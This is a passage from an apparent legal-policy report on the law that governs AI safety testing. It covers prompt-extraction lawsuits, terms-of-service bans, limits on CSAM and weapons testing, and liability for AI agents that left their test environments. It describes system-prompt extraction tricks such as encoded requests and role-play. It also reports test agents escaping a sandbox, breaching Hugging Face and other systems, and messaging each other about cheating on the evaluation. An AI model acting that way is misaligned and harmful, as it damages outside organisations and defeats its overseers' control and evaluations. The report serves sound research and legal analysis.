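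A separate filter that stops the system from revealing its hidden instructions is a harder case. A researcher who asks for the instructions in an encoded form, so that the filter will not recognise them, has arguably "avoided" a technical measure. A court would still have to decide whether the filter controls access to a copyrighted work or merely screens the model's answers. Computer code and carefully written instructions can qualify for copyright, but the Copyright Office takes the position that text a machine wrote without enough human authorship does not. Section 1201 may therefore not cover a filter that screens only the model's own future answers.

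### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because it is not generally known to, or "readily ascertainable through proper means" by, others who could profit from it. A developer's unpublished weights easily fit this definition, but it is uncertain whether its hidden instructions do.

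The owner then has to show *misappropriation*. This covers acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, and in some circumstances disclosing or using it without consent. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. They don't include reverse engineering, which means working out how a lawfully obtained product was made, for example by buying a rival's machine and taking it apart.

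James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called asking a model for its instructions a "widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering" in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). He said that people compete to be the first to get a new model's instructions. Fabio Marino, a lawyer quoted in the same article, thought it would be difficult to press a claim against someone who had legitimate access and simply asked the right questions.

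The best precedent for a developer is *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), which Eric Goldman, another law professor, mentions there. The Fifth Circuit held that photographing a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane could be improper, even though the photographers had not trespassed. A court could similarly decide that a developer had done enough to protect its instructions and that using an unusually clever prompt to extract them was improper. Goldman points out that anyone can now look at the site on Google Earth, so what counts as reasonable protection changes with technology.

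Many terms of service forbid reverse engineering, and a developer may argue that breaking such a term makes the method an improper way to obtain a trade secret. But Camilla Hrdy, who has written several papers on trade secrets in AI, told Bloomberg Law that information easily obtained from a publicly released AI product should not become a trade secret just because the company adds "no reverse engineering" to its terms. That seems right for a prompt that the model reveals to anyone who asks twice, but it is less clear for instructions that come out only after hundreds of carefully designed attempts.

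Once a set of instructions is on a popular website, it is also no longer secret, because competitors generally know it. Later readers then face little legal risk. The person who first published it faces the most, because she may have destroyed the secret. Some developers avoid the question by publishing their instructions themselves. Pathway Medical noted that Anthropic does this.

### OpenEvidence and its rivals

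OpenEvidence makes a chatbot that uses medical research to answer doctors' questions. The company's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) says members of the public could ask the chatbot two questions a week, while health professionals had free, unlimited use. American professionals signed up with their National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit government-issued number.

Pathway, a Montreal company, sold a competing product. OpenEvidence alleged that in September 2024 Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, opened an account using the number of a real medical professional in Florida. In November he allegedly sent dozens of prompts meant to reveal the system's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt. Some were mixed in with medical questions. One began by asking about the side effects of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, and then asked for the system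 prompt. He also typed "Haha pwned!!", a phrase from well-known articles about prompt injection. OpenEvidence presented it as a taunt.

OpenEvidence sent Pathway a cease-and-desist letter on 19 December 2024 and later alleged that Pathway had tried to use the platform again after the letter. Pathway offered a "voluntary pause" and said the prompts were benign and sent in good faith. OpenEvidence sued two months later. In its complaint, OpenEvidence accepts that rivals may test each other's products, and compares this to a soft-drink maker buying and tasting a competitor's soda. It compares prompt injection to sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe.

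In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. It described the incident as a single 15-minute chat in which the bot kept answering, in different words, that the question was outside its scope. Mullie was a licensed doctor in Canada, where doctors do not have the American number, and had used his own name and email address. Pathway also said that OpenEvidence's technical lead had posed as a doctor to open an account on Pathway's service. The table sets out the two companies' main arguments on four of the claims.

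| Claim | What OpenEvidence alleged | How Pathway answered |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Pathway obtained, or threatened to obtain, the hidden instructions and used what it learned in its own product. | OpenEvidence never said what the secret was, and described only attempts to get it. |
| Hacking (CFAA) | Mullie entered with someone else's credentials and bypassed protections. Investigating and blocking the accounts cost well over $5,000. | The website was public, he obtained nothing, and blocking a rival's account is not technological harm. |
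| Section 1201 | Identity checks, passwords and built-in refusals protected copyrighted software, and Mullie got around them. | He used an ordinary account as intended, prompting is not circumvention, and the prompts failed anyway. |
| Contract | He broke terms against impersonation, automated searching and attempts to circumvent protective measures. | The site did not make unregistered users accept the terms, and the alleged breach caused no harm. |

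OpenEvidence's fifth claim, for unfair competition under Massachusetts law, rested largely on the same events. OpenEvidence asked for damages, access to Pathway's source code and internal messages, and the destruction of any product containing its secrets.

Pathway's best argument on trade secrets was that nothing had been taken. The civil provisions cover acquiring, disclosing or using a secret but do not mention attempts. The criminal provisions do cover attempts, but they require an intention to benefit someone other than the owner economically. Courts have taken the civil requirement seriously in other AI disputes. xAI sued OpenAI over engineers who had left with confidential files. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged misappropriation by OpenAI itself. She later dismissed an amended version without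 letting xAI amend it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

Pathway's answer to the contract claim was weaker. US courts often refuse to enforce terms that a website links to without asking visitors to accept them. But Mullie had registered an account, and OpenEvidence said that he accepted the terms by doing so, so an argument about unregistered visitors does not obviously help him.

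The court never decided any of this. In June 2025 OpenEvidence filed separate suits against Doximity, which runs a network for doctors, and Veracity-Health. Doximity announced in August that it was buying Pathway. In October OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case *without prejudice*, which left it free to bring the claims again, and said it would pursue them in the Doximity suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

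Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* gives more detail on the Doximity case. Some of the disputed prompts gave the chatbot a character to play and told it to repeat its rules verbatim. The defendants admitted that they had "caused queries regarding a 'system prompt'" to be sent. But they argued that the instructions could not be secret if any member of the public could ask for them, and that OpenEvidence had again alleged only an attempt. OpenEvidence responded with a new complaint that dropped the trade secret and copyright claims but kept the contract claim, which survived another motion to dismiss. This means that the contract claim was plausible enough to continue, not that OpenEvidence had proved it.

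Doximity and Pathway responded in November 2025 by accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts in a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. On 15 October 2026, all three companies told the judge that they had reached a settlement in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Five days later, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) described the dispute as settled. The court will therefore not decide in this case whether prompt injection is an improper means of learning a secret or circumvention under section 1201.

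Pathway and Doximity compete with OpenEvidence for the same users, and neither was doing safety research. Pathway itself described the prompts as the kind of benchmarking that companies routinely do on each other. A developer would find it harder to convince a judge that an academic wanted to copy its product, or to claim that it lost customers, as OpenEvidence did. But motive matters much less to a contract claim, because a term that forbids attempts to get around protective measures applies equally to a rival and to someone who intends to report a flaw.

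### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's Terms of Use of December 2024 barred users from trying to "reverse engineer, decompile or discover" the components of its services, including its models. They also barred users from extracting data or output "automatically or programmatically", bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations", and using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 had similar clauses on reverse engineering and competing products. They also prohibited access by bots or scripts unless the user had an API key, which lets a customer's own software send prompts. Companies revise these documents often, and some add exceptions for research, so testers have to check the version they accept.

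Read literally, a ban on discovering a model's "components" covers much of the research on backdoors and hidden objectives, and a ban on bypassing safety mitigations covers every jailbreak. The ban on automatic extraction is odd because a paying customer's software normally collects output automatically. A court would probably try to read that ban so that the product stays usable, but a researcher who sends 30,000 prompts can't be sure the court's reading would permit it.

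Law firms are advising developers to adopt stricter terms. Steptoe recommends explicitly banning prompt injection, model extraction (copying a model by training another on its answers) and the bulk harvesting of output, making users click to accept the terms, and spelling out remedies for attempts to bypass safeguards. A researcher who accepted such terms could not argue, as Pathway did, that nobody had agreed to them, and even an unsuccessful prompt injection would be a breach.

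The Veracity case shows how a developer can use contract law when trade secret law doesn't help. OpenEvidence accused Veracity of sending its product more than 600 tailored questions and training a model to imitate the answers. It sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but not for trade secret theft. Steptoe suggests this may be because anyone who uses the product can see its answers. Researchers also study a system's answers, and they usually need far more than 600.

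Damages for a breach will often be small, because the researcher has paid for her prompts and used them to learn about the model. The developer could claim the cost of investigating her account, although she would reply that it chose to spend the money. It could also ask for an injunction ordering her to stop, though closing her account would be simpler.

A developer may not be able to rely on other state-law claims instead. In the Ziff Davis case, Judge Stein also dismissed a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on the publisher's articles, because federal copyright law displaces state claims that protect equivalent rights. A developer that claimed unjust enrichment over copied text could face the same objection. Courts are less consistent about whether copyright law displaces contract claims.

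OpenAI accused the New York Times of breaching its terms of use after the newspaper sued it in December 2023. The Times had attached examples of OpenAI's models reproducing Times articles nearly word for word. In a February 2024 motion to dismiss parts of the suit, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts and that the prompts were deceptive and violated its terms. The Times replied that it had only used the product to look for evidence of copying.

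OpenAI used the word "hack" to argue a motion that did not seek damages from the Times for hacking or breach of contract. The motion did not stop the case. In 2025 Judge Stein let the Times proceed with its claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users, and he later applied the same reasoning to Ziff Davis. Sookman reports that in the Ziff Davis ruling he relied partly on "numerous examples of infringing outputs". Courts can therefore take prompted output seriously as evidence, whatever the terms say about how to obtain it. The episode may still worry researchers, because testing for memorised text is ordinary research on language models and OpenAI described a version of it to a federal court as hacking.

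### Steps 2 and 3 of the invented case

In step 2, the researcher tries to get the hosted coding model to reveal its hidden instructions. Section 1201 is unlikely to prohibit this if she uses prompts alone, since the Copyright Office has said it does not regard such prompting as circumvention. Defeating a separate filter would be riskier. If a court considered that circumvention, the security research exemption would probably not protect her, because she is working on the developer's servers without its authorisation.

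Her trade secret position is better than Mullie's in most respects. She has a valid account, gave her real details and does not sell a rival product. But Pathway's strongest defence was that it had obtained nothing, and she may lose that defence by obtaining the text. She would then have to argue that the text was never secret, or that a conversation with the model is lawful reverse engineering. Both are good arguments, but no court ruled on either in the OpenEvidence cases.

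She can reduce the risk by publishing less. Her research question is whether the instructions mention the organisation, so she could report the answer and quote only the relevant line. Publishing the full text would let competitors use anything valuable in it, and could also expose her to an ordinary claim for copyright infringement. She would have a much stronger claim to *fair use*, the exception that allows some copying without permission, if she quoted one line for criticism.

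She is most exposed under contract law. If the terms ban bypassing protective measures, she probably breaches the contract by getting the model to ignore an order to keep its instructions private. The developer would have trouble proving much loss, but it could close her account before she reached step 3.

Fine-tuning a copy of the model carries less risk because the developer sells fine-tuning to its customers. The Register's finding on section 1201 also mentions fine-tuning. The researcher never receives the weights and learns only from the tuned copy's answers, so a trade secret claim would be hard to build. She could still breach the terms if the usage policy forbids the kind of training examples she uploads. To bring out the weak code, she may want to upload examples of insecure programs, which an automated review could mistake for an attempt to build a tool for attackers.

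She could instead train an open model on the hosted model's answers, to see whether the tendency to write weak code passes from one to the other. This would be a natural test for subliminal learning, and it would keep her fine-tuning off the developer's servers. But a ban on using output to develop competing models might cover it, depending on whether a small research model that nobody sells counts as a competitor.

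## Which tests does a developer's permission not make lawful?

A developer's consent could settle most of these questions, but some tests stay risky, or illegal, even when the developer has asked for them. The developer can choose not to enforce its own terms of service. Its consent would also answer most charges of hacking its computers, because that offence depends on a lack of authorization. However, the developer can't suspend the rest of the criminal law, or waive the rights of a publisher or of a company whose server an agent enters during a test.

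### Child sexual abuse material

A tester who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may be committing a serious crime. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that AI-generated CSAM is generally illegal in the United States and that no federal law protects companies or researchers who test for it. People charged with possession have a federal defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That defence might help a researcher whose model produced such an image unexpectedly, but it would not help one measuring how often a model's safeguards fail, which takes many deliberate attempts.

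Testers can instead check separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict adult nudity. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict both can combine them. This check is lawful, but it doesn't show whether the product's filters would stop the combination. Removing one of the two concepts from the training data may not prevent the combination either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that after her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as images of children, they could still get the model to combine it with another, in this case to show a child wearing glasses.

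Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, or the president could issue an order, but a later administration could withdraw either. To address the risk of offenders posing as safety testers, Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would exclude every independent researcher.

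Congress has not acted on calls for a safe harbor. CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*, a January 2026 commentary, called for one, along with hearings, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs. The closest bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write a framework for finding and removing CSAM in training data, but it does not cover the testing of outputs. Congress Docket's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since the bill was introduced and sent to a Senate committee in July 2025. Senators are at least willing to write narrow immunities in this area, since the Senate passed the Safe Cloud Storage Act in May 2026. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) explains that the bill would protect approved companies that store CSAM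 for law enforcement.

Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for other states to create a safe harbor for good-faith prevention work, but neither would stop a federal prosecution.

Britain has gone further. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that making or possessing these images is already a crime when AI generates them. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that existing law either blocked companies from testing for such material or exposed them to significant legal risk. Section 111 of the Act is meant to fix this. It took effect on 29 June 2026, but it only lets the government create a defence through regulations, for people whom a minister has authorised to test. Testers have no new defence until Parliament approves those regulations.

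The defence could eventually cover tests for extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and written advice on abusing children. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says authorisation may carry conditions and fees, and testers who break the conditions could be fined. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* names AI developers and child protection organisations as examples of bodies that might qualify. An independent academic could presumably apply, but the section gives her no right to approval.

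Section 72 creates a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying software adapted to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. It had not taken effect by late August 2026. People who prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence, which might help a researcher who downloads such software to study it. Any images she produced would still fall under the older offences.

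### Weapons information

A tester often can't tell whether a model's answer about weapons is illegal to share. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. This "Restricted Data" can originate outside the government. The government has long interpreted the Act to make such data secret from the moment anyone works it out, a doctrine known as "born secret". A language model might therefore produce classified information by combining public facts into an accurate design detail.

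In 1979, the government relied on the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer had worked from public sources and interviews. A federal judge granted an injunction, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

The most serious disclosure offence requires an intention to injure the United States or help a foreign country, which a researcher testing a safeguard would not have. A lesser offence covers people who disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose. Publishing a working design detail might count as this lesser offence. A researcher can't easily check whether the detail works, because officials with security clearances may not confirm it and most of the developer's staff will not know. Anthropic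 dealt with this by having the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, test its models, but an independent researcher has no comparable arrangement.

US export rules reach much further, into unclassified technology for missiles, chemical plants and some biological equipment. A person can "export" technology by emailing it abroad or by showing it to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory. The rules generally exempt information that is already public and the results of basic research intended for publication. Sharing a model's answer that repeats a textbook is therefore unlikely to break them. The rules are less clear about a technical answer that nobody has published, especially if a research group with members from several countries keeps its transcripts on a shared drive.

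British law also makes it an offence to collect or record information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the statute has expressly included academic research and journalism among the reasonable excuses. A hobbyist with the same transcripts would find it harder to show that she was doing either.

Much useful testing requires none of this material. A researcher can ask about related public science, or check whether the model refuses a dangerous request without pressing it for a complete answer. These tests reveal less about what a determined attacker could obtain, but learning the rest lawfully is difficult without a government partner.

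### Other people's data and text

If a model repeats someone's private address from its training data, the developer can't consent on that person's behalf. A researcher who stores the output may also take on legal duties. Under European and British data protection law, whoever decides why and how to process personal data is its *controller*, and a researcher who extracts thousands of names and addresses from a model probably becomes one. She then needs a lawful basis for keeping the data, has to secure it, and may have to inform the people concerned. The law relaxes some of these duties for research. For example, it can excuse her from contacting people when that would take disproportionate effort.

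A developer's permission does help with one British offence, knowingly or recklessly obtaining personal data without the controller's consent. If the developer is the controller, it can give that consent. Re-identifying people in anonymised data is a related offence, for which Parliament created a testing defence in 2018. The tester must be checking whether the anonymisation works, must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest, and must not intend damage or distress. She must also notify the data protection regulator or the responsible controller, within 72 hours where feasible. She doesn't need prior authorisation, so this defence is far more useful to an independent researcher than the power Parliament created in 2026.

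The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, so a researcher there is more likely to be sued for publishing private facts than for holding them.

Copyright in a memorised passage belongs to its author or publisher. The *New York Times* could prompt OpenAI's models for its own articles without infringing copyright, but a researcher who extracts another person's novel makes a copy of it. Fair use probably covers copying done to measure memorisation, but courts apply that defence case by case, and damages can reach $150,000 for a registered work if a court finds the infringement wilful.

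She can lower both risks without weakening the study much. To measure memorisation, she can record the length of each match and keep only a few short examples of the text as evidence. For personal data, she can search for her own details or those of volunteers.

### Agents that left their tests

The hardest cases involve computers whose owners don't know that a test is happening. In early July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the test environment had one link to the outside world, through another company's software. The models got out through that link on 9 July and two days later entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions. OpenAI identified its own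 models as the source some days later. An independent review found that several hundred agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to cheat on the evaluation, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some of the test environments connected.

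National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that OpenAI's agents also entered RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and an Australian government website. The article quotes a Florida lawsuit that alleges a total of several dozen incidents by 25 September, including attempts on the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, but the targets were simulated, so no outside organisation suffered a breach. Developers also hire contractors for this kind of testing. Irregular, a security company, has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

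### Recklessness and intent

Section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA applies when someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could plausibly call it reckless to tell a highly capable model to exploit software flaws while its safeguards are off and it has some route to the internet.

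That argument covers the damage, but the provision also requires intentional access, and a tester whose agent escapes did not obviously intend to access anything outside the test. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, but they offer two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that accidentally damaged cars.

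Neither case quite fits a researcher whose containment fails. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, though he misjudged the harm, and Porsche meant its update to reach the cars. Both precedents work better against someone who deliberately points an agent at outside systems. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool may help a prosecutor somewhat, because people are normally responsible for what they do with their tools, but that assistant was carrying out its user's request.

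Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a tester who ignored a warning. Suppose her logs showed that the agent kept trying to reach outside addresses, but she left the connection open and ran the agent again. A jury could infer that she expected it to get out, and being nearly certain of a result can amount to intending it. After the publicity in 2026, a tester would also struggle to argue that she had never considered the possibility.

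Enforcement may also become stricter. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to enter or damage computers illegally. The order doesn't change the elements of the offence.

Victims can sue under section 1030(g) if a violation causes them damage or loss. They have to prove the violation, including that the access was intentional. The section also excludes claims for negligent design or manufacture of software. A developer could try to use that exclusion if the complaint were really about how it built the model, but someone who only ran the model would find that exclusion harder to use.

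An ordinary negligence claim may suit a victim better, because it requires only that a failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. But some states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and a company that has to investigate and clean up an intrusion mostly suffers that kind of loss.

### The first lawsuits

Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the breach. LASST argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without authorization. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

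The complaint relies on California's hacking statute, which covers people who knowingly and without permission access a computer or cause someone or something else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Since January 2026, that section has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

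Even if OpenAI loses that defence, LASST still has to prove knowledge to hold it liable. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports an allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. Even if that is true, OpenAI could have known that its agents were dangerous without knowing that they were entering Hugging Face.

The court may never reach this point. LASST does not claim that anyone hacked it, and it is suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. OpenAI will probably argue that LASST has not met it.

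Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He cites the agent incidents and asks the court to block the development of new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. By early October 2026, the incidents had led to these two reported suits but no reported criminal charge or settlement. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill from the same month that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

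### Developer, contractor or tester?

A court dividing the blame would probably look at who controlled the model's safeguards, the network and the task. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI controlled all three. If a contractor had built the test environment and left it connected by mistake, while the developer had switched off the safeguards, they might share the fault. Their contract could settle who eventually paid, but it would not bind the victim, who could sue either.

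An independent researcher usually doesn't control the model's safeguards or its original training, which helps her case. But she chooses the task, and she also controls the network if the agent's commands run on her own machine. If they run in a workspace on the developer's servers, more of the responsibility shifts to the developer. California's rule about autonomous AI applies to her in both cases because she "used" the system. If she fine-tuned it first, she also "modified" it.

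Developers of recent models have often given the warning that she might say she should have received. Anyone who has read about Astra's simulated attacks knows that an agent can leave its assigned task, though ordinary coding work is much less likely to provoke this than a hacking exercise.

A developer's promise not to sue would not protect a researcher from the owner of a computer that her AI agent entered. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research might not protect her either, because it covers access for the purpose of testing, and she never meant to test that computer.

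### Step 4 of the invented case

In step 4, the researcher runs the hosted coding model as an agent to see whether it also writes weak code when it builds and installs software by itself. Installing software normally means downloading it, but her question doesn't require a live internet connection. These precautions would make an escape less likely and would count in her favour if one happened:

- Run the agent's commands in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that she can delete, with no route to the internet. Give it local copies of the packages it will need.
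- Use network controls to enforce the limit. An instruction is not enough, as Anthropic's incidents showed, and in the UK institute's simulations a clear prohibition reduced Astra's out-of-bounds attacks without eliminating them.
- Use a separate program to pass text between the virtual machine and the hosted model, and turn off any web tools that the developer's service provides. The machine itself then needs no outside link of the kind OpenAI's models exploited.
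- Check the barrier with an ordinary program before the first run and after every change to the set-up.
- Keep real passwords, access keys and personal files off the machine.
- Leave the model's safeguards on, and ask it to build ordinary software, not to attack anything.
- Limit the number of agents and the length of each run, log every command, and stop automatically at the first attempt to connect to an outside address.

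She should also write down the risks she considered and why she thought these measures sufficient. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to do this before reducing a model's safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence to a claim of recklessness. But if the record identifies a danger and she does nothing about it, it becomes evidence that she knew about it, so she has to act on what she writes.

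If the agent gets out anyway, she should stop it, preserve the logs and tell the affected organisation promptly. Doing so amounts to admitting that her test caused the intrusion, so a lawyer may want to see the message first. But the organisation may not know that anything has happened, and a long delay would make it much harder for her to show good faith.

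## How far does legal uncertainty deter testing?

Legal risk can stop a test even if nobody files a lawsuit. A researcher who ends up in a dispute has to pay lawyers and loses time, while most of the benefit of finding a flaw goes to other people.

A small calculation shows the effect. All its figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a test has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw, and that fixing the flaw early would save the public $1 million. The expected public benefit is then $100,000. The researcher would gain about $3,000 in career terms by choosing this test over a safer project. She thinks there is a 5% chance of a threatening letter, which would cost $20,000 to answer, and a 1% chance of a lawsuit, which would cost $300,000 to defend. Her expected legal cost is

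0.05 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $300,000 = $4,000.

That is more than $3,000, so she picks the safer project, and the public loses $100,000 in expected benefit. If everyone in her position reasons this way, there will be no lawsuits. An absence of lawsuits is therefore consistent with both negligible risk and complete deterrence.

Her decision depends on the chance of a lawsuit. If it were 0.2%, her expected cost would fall to $1,600 and she would go ahead. The break-even point is about 0.67%, and there are so few rulings on AI testing that a lawyer could hardly tell her whether her risk is above or below it. A $300,000 bill would also ruin many people, so a cautious researcher might decide against testing even if the chance were well below the break-even point. A university could remove the problem by promising to pay her legal costs, which suggests that people without an institution are the easiest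 to deter.

Some deterrence is useful. Fear of liability ought to discourage someone from running a hacking agent with an open internet connection. The deterrence worth measuring is the *chilling effect*, which is the loss of work that is both lawful and useful.

A company can impose these costs even with a weak claim. A guide for security researchers from the Cyberlaw Clinic at Harvard Law School (2024) describes cease-and-desist letters as a common form of legal threat. Such a letter is cheap to send, but the recipient has to find out whether the threat is serious.

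### Evidence from ordinary security research

The best data cover conventional software and devices. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies. In the first, four established researchers, two of them university faculty and two independent, sent nearly identical emails to 75 makers of consumer software and electronics, asking each for permission to test one product. Three of the researchers followed up by post when a company did not reply. Three other people had agreed to take part but withdrew, and two of the recruits feared retribution from companies they dealt with.

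Companies gave permission to the academics in 13 of 33 cases and to the independents in 2 of 20 (p = 0.028). These totals leave out 16 companies that may never have seen the request and six exchanges that the study team ended, mostly because the company wanted a phone call. With all 75 companies included, the relative gap is wider, at 13 of 38 against 2 of 37. Only five companies refused outright, and all five had been contacted by academics. Companies mostly ignored the independents.

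Of the 15 companies that gave permission, four wanted editorial control over the published report in return, and two wanted a non-disclosure agreement.

With two people on each side, the study can't fully separate the effect of a university affiliation from that of personal reputation. Ignoring an email is also not a threat. Still, the result suggests that asking first is a poor way for an independent researcher to remove legal risk.

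For the second study, a survey, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited 1,369 people from the archives of security mailing lists and received 110 usable responses, about 8%. Of the respondents, 49% had feared legal action over their research, 38% agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target, 22% had received a legal threat, and two people had been defendants in court.

The survey's wording was fairly neutral. The invitation mentioned "challenges" but not law, and the question about avoiding a target listed legal concerns alongside four other obstacles, such as a lack of data. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly about legal concerns as about the other obstacles. However, they were also slightly more likely to disagree strongly, so legal risk seems to matter a lot to some researchers and hardly at all to others. Some answers were inconsistent, since about a quarter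 of the people who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target.

The low response rate is the larger problem. If nobody outside the 110 people who answered had ever received a threat, the share among everyone invited would be under 2%, not 22%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how uncertain the overall rate remains. The survey could also underestimate the rate, since people who had already given up this kind of research were less likely to be on the mailing lists.

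Park and Thomas (2026) provide more recent and more detailed evidence in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*. They interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who help researchers in legal difficulty. The researchers described abandoning projects, withdrawing talks and keeping flaws to themselves because they were afraid to report them. Three said that buyers, some of them unidentified, had offered them "life-changing money" for unreported flaws.

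A summary of *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that interviewees named contract law as a risk far more often than anti-hacking law. Threats disrupted their work even when the legal basis was doubtful and the company never followed through. One lawyer said that appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a company back off. Interviewees had mixed experiences with their universities' lawyers, who work for the university and not the researcher.

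Park and Thomas recruited people who had already dealt with legal risk, so the interviews show what deterrence looks like but not how common it is. In *Above the Parapets* (2026), the campaign group disclose.io says flaws are being hoarded "at scale", which is more than 36 interviews can support. The same pattern does appear in an earlier set of interviews, covered by Help Net Security, in which security researchers described limits they had set for themselves, and some withheld publication altogether.

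None of these studies was specifically about AI models. A security researcher can often buy a device and take it apart at home, but most AI researchers who study a closed model need an account, and its terms expose them to the contract risk that interviewees mentioned most.

### Evidence from AI researchers

For AI there are no comparable numbers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who test AI systems. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues grouped what they heard into six themes:

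1. Researchers wait to see what others get away with and then copy it, so some work starts late or never starts.
2. Without clear guidance on publishing, some researchers share sensitive findings only with close contacts.
3. Some choose milder problems, such as attacks that produce text, over attacks that produce images or involve tools.
4. People with contacts inside a company seem to get into its access programme more easily.
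5. Researchers disagree about when to warn a company before publishing, and whether to release the prompts they used.
6. Researchers want to test closed products because millions of people use them, but only open models give them deep access.

Only the first three problems are about deterrence, and in them the fear of losing an account seems at least as important as the fear of a lawsuit. The paper doesn't give the number of people who reported each problem. The authors also warn that their sample leaves out people who decided against safety research or were put off by legal uncertainty, which would make deterrence look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the authors were campaigning for legal protection, and colleagues who talk to each other may be repeating the same few stories.

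The account suspensions at four AI companies are firmer evidence than impressions. Midjourney had suspended the most accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check whether each suspension was a response to research.

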